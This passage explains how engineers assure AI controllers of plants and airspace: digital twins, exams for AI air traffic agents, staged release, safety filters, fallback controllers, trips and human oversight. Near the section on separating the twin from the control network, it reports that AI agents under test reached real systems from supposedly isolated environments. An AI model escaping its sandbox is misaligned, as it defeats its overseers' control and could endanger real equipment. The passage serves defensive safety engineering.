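Keane and colleagues' case sets out the evidence to collect and the thresholds to meet, but they don't yet claim that the twin meets its goal. The case covers accuracy and fidelity rather than safety, because the twin is for training and testing agents, not for directing real aircraft. They also list known simplifications. For example, the twin can't simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at a certain speed "or greater" as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

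They also leave open whether engineers can assure the twin and an agent separately, because the two may interact in ways that tests of either one alone would miss. Chen and colleagues raise the same problem for twins with several learned components, since evidence that each component is accurate does not show that the whole system is.

### How accurate is the airspace twin?

The published results are encouraging but limited. Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's best single forecasts with a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, 27% lower than BADA's 23.0. Its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, 44% lower than BADA's 1,009. However, the predictor's training data came from July to September 2019, so the test shows little about how well it predicts today's traffic.

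An error of 566 feet a minute is also large in operational terms. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If the error persisted in one direction, the forecast altitude would be wrong by more than 1,000 feet within two minutes. The result meets the assurance case's minimum requirement, which is to outperform the standard model, BADA, but this does not show that the forecast is accurate enough for a particular decision.

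The random trajectories have to reproduce the spread of real flights as well as their average. For the 737-800, the simulated and real shares of flights that reached the bottom of their descent within a given time differed by up to 15.8 percentage points. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for this difference, and for now rely partly on whether the simulated and real distributions look similar. They also plan to check whether the twin's 95% intervals contain the real values 95% of the time.

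The project had clearer thresholds for training exercises. Pepper and colleagues recreated 31 exercises from the NATS college for trainee controllers. They gave the twin the instructions that trainees had issued and compared its trajectories with those of the college's simulator. College instructors suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation standards, were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors for all 31 exercises were well below both thresholds.

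*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same check for the three exercises used as exams. Average errors were 0.17–0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10–37 feet vertically. The share of aircraft within both thresholds was 100% in the first exercise, 97.9% in the second and 92.1% in the third. The researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand and judged that their errors would not significantly affect the exercises. This was sensible because one misplaced aircraft could create or remove a conflict without changing the average much. But these comparisons are between two simulators, so they show that the twin reproduces the college's exercises, not that it reproduces real flights.

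### Testing AI agents as trainee controllers

Carvell and colleagues adapted the college's basic course, which has to meet the UK regulator's requirements, into an exam for AI agents. Agents could practise on about 30 exercises but, like human trainees, could not see the exam exercises in advance. An instructor watched each agent control three 30-minute exam exercises and wrote a report on each one. A certified assessor used the reports to grade the agent as satisfactory or unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and the agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass.

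An exam of this kind is useful only if instructors broadly agree. To test this, Carvell and colleagues mixed recordings of human trainees and AI agents in 19 scenarios, and at least seven instructors scored each recording independently. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, and randomly reshuffled scores produced far lower values. The instructors were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring people. However, a correlation of 0.59 still allows considerable disagreement, which is a reason to have an assessor review the reports.

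The project tested two agents. Hawk follows rules its developers derived from interviews with experts and training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient routes. The exams therefore show little about agents whose policies are neural networks, although the project has also developed some.

| Agent and exam date | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
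|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft failed to reach their agreed altitudes for leaving the sector. Hawk's developers changed its logic to give these altitudes more priority, detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed altitude.

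The safety grades are the most informative result. Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the separation standard, but the assessor found several situations in which it had not ensured that they would stay apart. Hawk also kept aircraft separated throughout, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

Ensuring separation means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the altitude of another that is crossing its path. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed each other. This is safer than clearing the full climb based on a forecast that the paths will cross safely, because a slow pilot or an unexpected wind could make the forecast wrong.

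The same distinction applies to the reactor. A controller that held it at 89 °C for a month would have a perfect record if the extra coolant never failed, even though a failure at any time could have taken the reactor past its 92 °C limit. A controller that kept it below 87.3 °C would have been safe even if the extra coolant had failed for ten minutes. Counting how often the temperature passed the limit would not distinguish the two controllers.

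Even if the three exercises counted as independent trials, a perfect record would be compatible with a loss of separation in up to 63% of exercises. This figure comes from the exact formula, which replaces the rule of three's 3/n for so few trials. Examining how an agent kept aircraft apart therefore mattered, because it could reveal to the assessors weaknesses that had not yet caused a failure. The twin also includes an automated version of this check, which forecasts with wide margins for uncertainty and tests whether aircraft would stay apart without further instructions.

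In an account published by CANSO, a trade body for air traffic services, NATS instead attributed the first results to processing power and said the agent's design was solid. That may have been true of one agent, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Hawk improved after its developers changed its logic, though its safety grade remained unsatisfactory.

NATS (2026) reports that it used a platform based on the twin to assess trainee air traffic controllers in autumn 2025. An error during an assessment could make the result unfair but could not cause a collision, so by the reasoning of V&V 40 the twin needs less evidence for this use than for live control.

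### Staged release

Engineers can collect evidence under real conditions by giving a system more authority in stages. A common sequence is replay, shadow operation, advice and limited control.

In replay, the system receives past data in the order they arrived, and engineers compare its forecasts and proposals with what happened. Mistakes do no harm, and engineers can rerun a difficult day repeatedly. Project Bluebird has reached this stage. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, describes trials in which an agent controlled historical traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance.

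In shadow operation, the system receives live data but its commands are not carried out. This tests for problems that replay can hide, such as late messages, missing readings and slow calculations. Replay may also use historical weather data that is more accurate than the forecasts available at the time. Project Bluebird planned a live shadow trial of a sector for 2026, which Keane and colleagues expected to be the first of its kind in the world. As of early October 2026, the partners do not appear to have published its outcome.

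A shadow trial can't directly show what would have happened if the system had been in control. Suppose the reactor's operator adds 4 points of coolant while the twin proposes 2. The next reading tests the twin's forecast for 4 points but not for 2. In air traffic control, the real and proposed paths diverge as soon as the agent's instruction differs from the human controller's, and the rest of the agent's plan exists only in simulation. The evidence from a shadow trial therefore depends partly on the twin's accuracy.

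At the advice stage, the system can only recommend actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes such a stage, though it appears to be a teaching example rather than a report of a real trial. An agent recommends instructions for one sector, a controller can accept, change or reject them, and the twin runs in parallel to check the agent's performance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is introducing a tool at this stage on a larger scale. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that the $875 million system, called SMART, uses more than 200 data sources to recommend routes and schedules to the managers who plan traffic flows. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA will first pilot SMART at three airports around Washington, DC. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company is building SMART, says "the machine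 never makes a decision". Don Beyer, a member of Congress from the area, objects that the FAA is testing an unproven system on his constituents.

A human decision-maker reduces the system's influence only if that person has the time and information to reject a bad recommendation. The pilot program could provide evidence on this if the FAA records which recommendations managers reject, why, and what happens after they accept one.

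Limited control allows the system to act within narrow bounds. The reactor's twin might adjust the coolant by up to 2 points from the existing controller's setting, and only while the temperature is below 86 °C. A wrong adjustment would then add at most 1 °C in a minute. Even with no extra coolant, a reactor at 86 °C would take more than 14 minutes to reach 92 °C. The existing controller would have time to take over.

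Engineers should decide in advance what evidence would justify wider bounds. Even if the days were independent, 30 days of limited control without an unsafe command would not rule out unsafe commands on about one day in ten. If engineers then corrected the surrogate's self-heating rate from 2% to 5%, the new model would be better but would still need its own replay and shadow tests, because the 30-day record came from the old model.

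## Which automatic safeguards must stand between the AI and the equipment?

No realistic trial can rule out a rare unsafe command, so engineers put automatic safeguards between the AI and the equipment. Each safeguard stops some unsafe commands and misses others. The table lists four common ones, starting with the one closest to the AI.

| Safeguard | Information it needs | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
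|---|---|---|---|
| Command limits | The proposed command and the previous one | The actuator stays within a set range and speed | Every permitted command is safe in every state |
| Safety filter | The current state and a model of what follows | The system stays within its limits | The model's errors are bounded, and a safe command always exists |
| Simplex arrangement | The current state and the states from which a fallback controller can recover | The fallback controller takes over in time | The switch is fast enough, and the fallback controller works |
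| Safety instrumented system | A few measurements and fixed limits | The plant shuts down, except with a stated small probability | Engineers test it regularly, and it shares no faults with the other layers |

### Limits on commands

The simplest safeguard restricts the commands the AI can send. In the invented reactor, it might keep the extra coolant between 0 and 8 points and let it change by at most 2 points a minute. It uses no model or thermometer, so errors in either cannot affect it. But it limits only the valve, so it would still allow a constant command of no extra coolant, under which a reactor at 84 °C would exceed its 92 °C operating limit in the 23rd minute.

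A stricter limit could also protect the temperature. If at least 1.2 extra points always flowed, a reactor that started below 92 °C would never exceed it. However, holding the reactor at 83 °C takes only 0.3 points, so this limit would push the temperature below its target. Speed limits can also cause harm, because at 2 points a minute the valve would need four minutes to reach full cooling in an emergency. Engineers may therefore apply the speed limit to the AI's commands but not to a fallback controller's.

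### Control barrier functions

A safety filter limits the AI's commands according to the state of the system. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes three typical components: a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how to intervene. Many filters intervene by solving a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the one the AI proposed, so a command that is already safe passes unchanged.

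One way to define a safe command uses a control barrier function h, which measures the remaining margin and is negative in unsafe states. For a system that moves in steps, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard condition as

h(next) ≥ αh(now)

where α is between 0 and 1. For the reactor, let h = 12 − x and α = 0.8, so at least 80% of the margin must remain after each minute. At 90 °C (x = 10) the margin is 2, so at least 1.6 must remain and the next value of x may not exceed 10.4. The real reactor will be at 10.5 − 0.5u, so u must be at least 0.2. The same calculation for any temperature gives

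u ≥ 0.5x − 4.8

Below 89.6 °C, this filter accepts any coolant flow the AI proposes. At 92 °C, it requires 1.2 points of extra coolant. Even if the AI always proposed no extra coolant, the temperature would approach 92 °C more and more slowly and never exceed it.

A filter that uses the surrogate instead of the true equation gives no such protection. At 90 °C it predicts that x will be 10.2 without extra coolant, so it allows u = 0, but the true value is 10.5. If the AI kept proposing no extra coolant, the filtered reactor would exceed its operating limit and settle at 94.1 °C, less than a degree below the trip temperature.

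Engineers can correct for this, as in robust MPC, by allowing for the surrogate's largest error. Adding 0.36 °C to every forecast would raise the required coolant at 90 °C from 0.2 to 0.32 points and keep the real reactor below 92 °C. The filter would start to intervene at an only slightly lower temperature, 89.3 °C instead of 89.6 °C.

Random disturbances may have no known upper bound. Mestres and colleagues point out that no controller can then keep a system safe forever. They instead require the barrier condition to hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ at each step, which keeps the system safe for H steps with a probability of at least

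(1 − δ)ᴴ

To promise 99% safety over a day of one-minute steps, δ can be no more than about 7 in a million.

The required margin depends heavily on what engineers know about the disturbances. In the earlier stochastic MPC example, with normally distributed errors and a 1% risk each minute, the margin was 0.35 °C. If engineers knew only the mean and variance of those errors, the margin would be 1.49 °C under the formula that Mestres and colleagues derive.

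### Keeping a safe option open

The barrier condition is useful only if, in every permitted state, at least one available command can satisfy it. Once the fouled reactor of day 225 is above 88 °C, even the maximum coolant flow cannot stop it from heating up further. A filter with an exact model of the coolant's weakened effect would still find an acceptable command at every temperature up to 91.2 °C. Above that, no command would satisfy the condition, but the reactor would already have been beyond recovery since it passed 88 °C.

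Reachability analysis avoids this problem by calculating in advance the states from which the system can still avoid a violation. For the fouled reactor, these are the temperatures up to 88 °C. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as systems get larger. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that it grows exponentially with the number of variables when done with the usual grid-based methods, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical limit for one such method at six continuous variables.

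A predictive safety filter tests one path at a time instead of mapping every state. It simulates the proposed command followed by a known fallback plan, and allows the command only if the path stays safe and ends in a state known to be safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that this method had no safety violations in simulated driving tasks, because the car could always brake to a stop. A filter that used a neural network to estimate safety reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

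The reactor's predictive filter could check that the temperature would stay below 92 °C if the extra coolant failed for the next ten minutes. If it used the surrogate for this check, it would allow temperatures up to 89.8 °C, although the true limit is about 87.4 °C.

The digital twin can also serve as the filter, as in Cruzes's design. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar check for data centres, in which an optimiser must search again with a tighter constraint whenever its proposal fails in the twin. The check delays every decision, but it is useful because the twin includes effects that the optimiser's simpler model leaves out, such as brief power spikes.

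Other dangers depend on the order of events, which a temperature limit does not check. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains that shielding enforces rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A rule for the reactor might be "do not start the feed pump until coolant has flowed for two minutes". The shield needs reliable data on which steps the plant has completed, and it protects only against the sequences that engineers thought to forbid.

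### What happened on real machines?

Some of the clearest measurements come from robots. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put a barrier-function filter between learned policies and the motors of two physical robots. The filter enforced limits on joint positions, speeds, motor torques and collisions between parts of the robot. A humanoid whose policy had already been trained to respect its limits still violated them 10.04 times a second without the filter and 0.80 times a second with it, a 92% reduction. On a robot arm, the filter eliminated violations.

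The remaining violations on the humanoid fit the theory. Muraccioli and colleagues prove that if the error in the predicted acceleration never exceeds a known bound b, a joint's speed can exceed its limit by at most about b/λ, where λ is a setting of the filter. In simulation, where the model was almost perfect, there were no violations. Even this weaker guarantee no longer holds if the optimisation has no solution, so the robot also needs a fallback. The filter barely reduced performance when the policy stayed within its limits. At high speeds, it helped the humanoid operate for longer by preventing violations that would have triggered automatic shutdowns.

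Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter on a task closer to plant operation. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset moved a humanoid's arm to operate one of two neighbouring switches, neither of them energised, then deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong switch. The filter had to keep the tool 5 cm away from that switch, using a map the researchers built from the robot's camera. The filter would handle an AI's commands the same way as the person's.

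The robot never operated the wrong switch in 12 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, this result would be compatible with operating the wrong switch up to 22% of the time. The robot operated the right switch in ten attempts. In the other two, the researchers had changed the target, and the operator blamed the arm's limited reach. The smallest measured gap was 4.9 cm. The filter changed the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles when the robot stood farther from the wall and 26.78% when it stood closer.

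The filter also froze the arm for 61 seconds, because the tool had reached a position where the filter's geometric calculation failed. The arm stayed still until the operator intervened. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but a reactor whose coolant valve froze shut would keep heating up.

Liu and colleagues also tested an outdated map in simulation. After a control panel rotated by 5°, a filter using the old map prevented the robot from pressing the right button but caused no forbidden contact. With an updated map, the robot completed the task. The result is reassuring, but it comes from a single run with each map, and a different change might have hidden an obstacle from the filter.

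Other tests show how much the results depend on the model and the method:

- In the experiments by Mestres and colleagues on a four-legged robot, a filter that ignored random disturbances consistently violated the limits. Their probabilistic filter succeeded in four of five runs.
- *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports ten runs with each of five methods on a ground robot. Success rates ranged from 20% to 100%.
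- A quadrotor in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) avoided every obstacle, although its barrier function briefly became slightly negative. The filter's corrections also made it follow its target speed less accurately.
- The humanoid demonstration in *FAITH* (2026) provides no safety statistics, and its learned filter has no formal guarantee.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports a larger test, apparently on a simulated benchmark, of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements. In that test, a safety filter lowered task success only slightly, from 62.93% to 61.38%, and cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%, which is still more than a quarter.

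None of these hardware tests involved a process plant. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) comes closest, with a simulation of building heating. A filter enforced the building's limits on energy use with a minimal drop in performance, and the learned controller still cost 64.5% less to run than a rule-based one. Short robot tests and simulations support using filters, but they do not show that a filter is reliable enough to be a plant's last safeguard.

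### Simplex and the fallback controller

A plant also needs a way to run without the AI. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

This arrangement spares engineers from having to understand the neural network. They need to know only what the fallback controller can do and how much time it needs. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two examples, a balancing pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated a region of angles and speeds from which the fallback controller could restore balance. An index runs from 0 at the balance point to 1 at the edge of this region. The monitor switches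 to the fallback controller at 1 and returns control to the neural network only at 0.1, so the two controllers don't alternate rapidly.

The monitor should act on a predicted state rather than the current one, because a single bad command could take the system out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk but used the current state because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

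Suppose the reactor's fallback controller adds half a point of coolant for each degree above 80 °C. It can bring the reactor back from as high as 92 °C, but detecting a problem and opening the valve might take two minutes. If no extra coolant flows during that time, the monitor has to switch to the fallback controller at about 90.9 °C. A monitor that calculated the switching point from the surrogate would switch at 91.5 °C, and the reactor would reach 92.7 °C. The switching point also needs to fall as the plant ages, because fouling lowers the maximum temperature from which the fallback controller can bring the reactor back.

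The monitor can also check the AI's timing. In the pendulum experiment, it checked that new commands kept arriving, because the computer running the neural network had no guaranteed finishing time. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 available milliseconds. In the rover experiment, the researchers threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, and the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. These experiments demonstrate the design, but the researchers did not report failure rates that would show how reliable it is.

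### The safety instrumented system

If the other safeguards fail, the safety instrumented system shuts the plant down. In the reactor, this is the independent trip at 95 °C. It compares a measurement with a fixed limit, without using forecasts or information about the AI's intentions. This simplicity makes its reliability much easier to calculate. The other layers should act first because a shutdown interrupts production.

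IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protective function that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Average time between accidents with one dangerous demand a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 years |
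| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 years |

A "demand" is an event in which only the protective function can prevent an accident. The level applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve, so a highly reliable computer can't make up for a valve that sticks. The level also requires a disciplined design process, because a failure probability calculated from component faults does not cover mistakes in the specification or software.

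Regular testing matters because a trip can break without anyone noticing until it is needed. If hidden faults occur at an average rate r and engineers test every T years, the average probability of failure is approximately

rT/2

A trip that develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and is tested every year has a 0.5% probability of failing when needed, which is within the range for SIL 2. Testing it every two years would raise that probability to 1%.

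Engineers can make this calculation for a simple trip because they have failure records for its parts, but they have no comparable records for a neural network's errors. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 realistic demands without a failure to show through testing alone that the network fails in at most 0.5% of demands. This is a strong reason to keep learned components out of the last layer.

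### Why the layers must be independent

If the reactor has one dangerous demand a year and its trip fails 0.5% of the time, it will have an accident once in 200 years on average. This assumes that whatever caused the demand did not also disable the trip. Suppose the trip shares a thermometer with the twin and the safety filter, and a fault in it disables both the filter and the trip in 5% of demands. The yearly accident rate is then

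0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.055

or one accident in about 18 years. A trip ten times as reliable would extend this only to about 20 years, while halving the share of common faults would extend it to 33.

For example, suppose a thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the filter contains the true equation, and the AI keeps proposing no extra coolant. The filtered reactor would heat up towards 95.75 °C while the thermometer showed at most 92.75 °C. A trip with its own accurate thermometer would shut the reactor down at 95 °C, but a trip that used the faulty one would not act.

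Adding identical copies gives limited protection. Suppose the trip has three thermometers, each with a 1% chance of having failed, and acts when at least two read above the limit. If the failures were independent, two or more thermometers would have failed 0.03% of the time. If 5% of each thermometer's failures came from a cause that disabled all three, these shared failures would add another 0.05%. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main concern about shared failures in the digital controls of nuclear plants is a software fault present in every copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for systems with learned components.

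Nesti and colleagues' rover partly follows this principle. Its monitor and fallback controller use simple rules instead of a neural network, but they depend on the same laser scanner as the network. They also run on the same chip, where software separates them from the network. A faulty scanner or a power fault could therefore affect both the network and its safeguards, so a plant's trip should have its own sensors and hardware and, where possible, a separate power supply.

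The AI can also make accidents more likely without damaging any safeguard. A controller that runs the reactor closer to 92 °C to increase production might cause one dangerous demand a month instead of one a year. With the same 0.5% failure probability, the reactor would have an accident about once every 17 years. Engineers therefore need to recalculate the required integrity level when an AI changes how the plant runs.

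### Separating the twin from the control network

A digital twin often needs large computers and outside software, and sometimes a cloud connection. Each of these gives attackers or malfunctioning software another route to the plant's operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers can reduce the danger by putting the twin on a separate network and having the plant send data to it, so that the twin never has to log in to the plant. Official guidance, including CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), also favours this arrangement.

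A data diode is hardware that lets data flow only from the plant to the twin. It has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the twin's side, so no software error can reverse the flow. This suits a twin that only advises, because an operator can read the recommendation and enter it separately. The diode does not protect the plant from an operator who follows bad advice, so the plant still needs its filter and trip.

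A twin that controls the plant needs a return path, but that path can carry very little data. The reactor's twin could send one number a minute, the proposed coolant flow. A gateway on the plant's side would accept the number only if it came from the twin, was recent and was between 0 and 8 points, and would reject everything else. The safety filter and fallback controller should also be on the plant's side, so they keep working if the link fails. An attacker who took over the twin could still propose any flow in the permitted range, but could not switch off the filter.

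Engineers should test the separation between the AI and the equipment rather than rely on a network diagram. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated.

Model updates need the same care as live commands, because an update can weaken a safeguard without breaking any network rule. Suppose the reactor's filter used the twin's surrogate, and automatic recalibration lowered the surrogate's self-heating factor from 1.02 to 1.00. The filter would let the AI run the reactor without extra coolant at any temperature up to 92 °C. The filter should therefore have its own copy of the model that neither the AI nor the twin can change.

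An engineer who wants to update that copy should test the new version away from the plant, have a second person approve it and keep the old version ready to restore. A digital signature lets the plant's computer reject any file that differs from the approved one. The trip needs stricter protection, such as a physical key that must be turned before anyone can change its program. In 2017, attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where the key switch had been left in the position that allowed programming.

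## What can human operators oversee, and what can they not?

Engineers choose the limits that automatic safeguards enforce, and operators usually have to handle whatever the safeguards don't cover. People can oversee an AI in three ways. Under approval, a person must accept each action before the equipment carries it out. Under supervision, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With limits set in advance, people decide what the AI may do, in which operating modes and with which version of the model, and nobody has to review each action.

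In the invented reactor, an operator who had to approve each action would confirm a coolant flow every minute, or 480 times in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor would watch the temperature and switch to the fallback controller if something looked wrong. An engineer who set limits in advance might let the AI add up to 2 points of coolant while the temperature was below 86 °C, and would not need to be present while it ran.

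### How much time is there to intervene?

To intervene, an operator has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. Suppose an alarm sounds at the reactor's 92 °C operating limit while no extra coolant is flowing. The temperature will reach the 95 °C trip in about 4.6 minutes. If the operator takes 30 seconds to notice the alarm, two minutes to find the cause, 30 seconds to decide and one minute to open the valve, the coolant will arrive after four minutes, when the reactor is at 94.6 °C. If the diagnosis took a minute longer, the reactor would shut down before the coolant arrived.

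The operator's time to respond ends when the remedy stops working, which may be well before the trip. In the fouled reactor of day 225, extra coolant stops being enough at 88 °C. An alarm at 84 °C would come 27 minutes before the trip, but extra coolant could still help only during the first 14 minutes.

Engineers can give operators more time by setting the alarm at a lower temperature. In a clean reactor, an alarm at 88 °C leaves 12.9 minutes instead of 4.6, but it would also give more false alarms.

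No alarm setting would give a person enough time to control a fusion plasma. The policy at TCV sent 10,000 commands a second, so it would have sent about 2,500 in the quarter of a second a person needs just to press a button when a light comes on. Even the 300 milliseconds of warning available at DIII-D would leave a person almost no time to diagnose or decide.

### The ironies of automation

Even with plenty of time, operators may be poorly prepared to take over, because automation changes what they practise and know. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that a more advanced control system can make the operator's contribution more crucial, because designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.

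An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so years of monitoring can turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who had to take over the reactor at 84 °C, with no extra coolant flowing, could spend most or all of the 27 minutes before the trip working that out.

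Operators also find monitoring difficult. Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies install automatic controllers because the controllers outperform operators, and then ask the operators to check them. Operators can't follow a computer's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

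Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People with poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening) took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control people kept.

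A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that having a machine carry out actions helped in normal conditions but made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. This is a reason to let operators keep some hands-on work even when a machine does it better.

Loss of skill is harder to measure because it happens slowly. CISA warns in its guidance that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a continuing project with the UK's AI Security Institute, lists deskilling among the risks that may be hard to detect until after a disruption. Neither gives measurements, but some of the best-known figures come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial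 intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

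People who work with automation often trust it too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring tasks: users overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on incorrect advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the second form in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

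| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show whether the advice would help or harm overall, because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no advice. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and a plant would not keep for long a control system that made so many mistakes. Operators who saw a wrong proposal only once a month might be even less likely to catch it.

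A larger simulated study of 223 health professionals did compare AI advice with no advice. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably an odds ratio), while wrong advice reduced accuracy well below what people achieved alone. The review also finds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

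In a randomised experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, 2,784 people did a simple data-labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A reactor display that lets operators accept a proposal with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would probably also make them less likely to correct errors.

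These results may not carry over exactly to control rooms. A radiologist reads one image at a time, whereas an operator works with a process that keeps changing and shows the effects of earlier decisions. In air traffic control, Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade how well AI agents handled traffic. Those grades don't measure how well human controllers reject an agent's bad advice.

### Alarm load in a simulated chemical plant

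In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied a setting much closer to the invented reactor. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. Each of four groups had a different kind of support. The most advanced kind was an AI that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

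Participants with the AI reacted to the two easier faults and recovered from them faster than a group that had everything except the AI. In the hardest test, a cooling fault set off many alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes, after which a colleague in the field was assumed to have fixed the fault. The AI made no statistically significant difference to the error rate in this test (p = 0.176), although with 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

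The researchers also estimated each group's chance of success in this test with two statistical models:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms and paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms and paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The best set-up differs between the two models, but in both the AI changed the chance of success by no more than five percentage points. In both, success was also more likely with prioritised alarms than with basic ones. A direct comparison of the two alarm groups supports this (p = 0.034), but it was one of about 30 tests on the same pair, one or two of which would probably look significant by chance.

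The number of alarms was among the strongest predictors of failure in both models. That doesn't prove that alarms cause failure, since an operator who is losing control of a reactor also sets off more of them. But a twin that adds its own warnings when many alarms are already sounding could easily make the operator's job harder, and CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further errors.

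### Checking the twin on its own display

An operator may also have to judge the AI on a screen that the twin itself produces. Suppose the reactor's display includes a countdown to the trip, calculated with the surrogate. The surrogate's self-heating rate is too low, so the countdown is too long:

| Temperature, with no extra coolant | Time to the trip on the display | Real time to the trip |
|---|---|---|
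| 84 °C | 66.7 minutes | 27.1 minutes |
| 88 °C | 31.7 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
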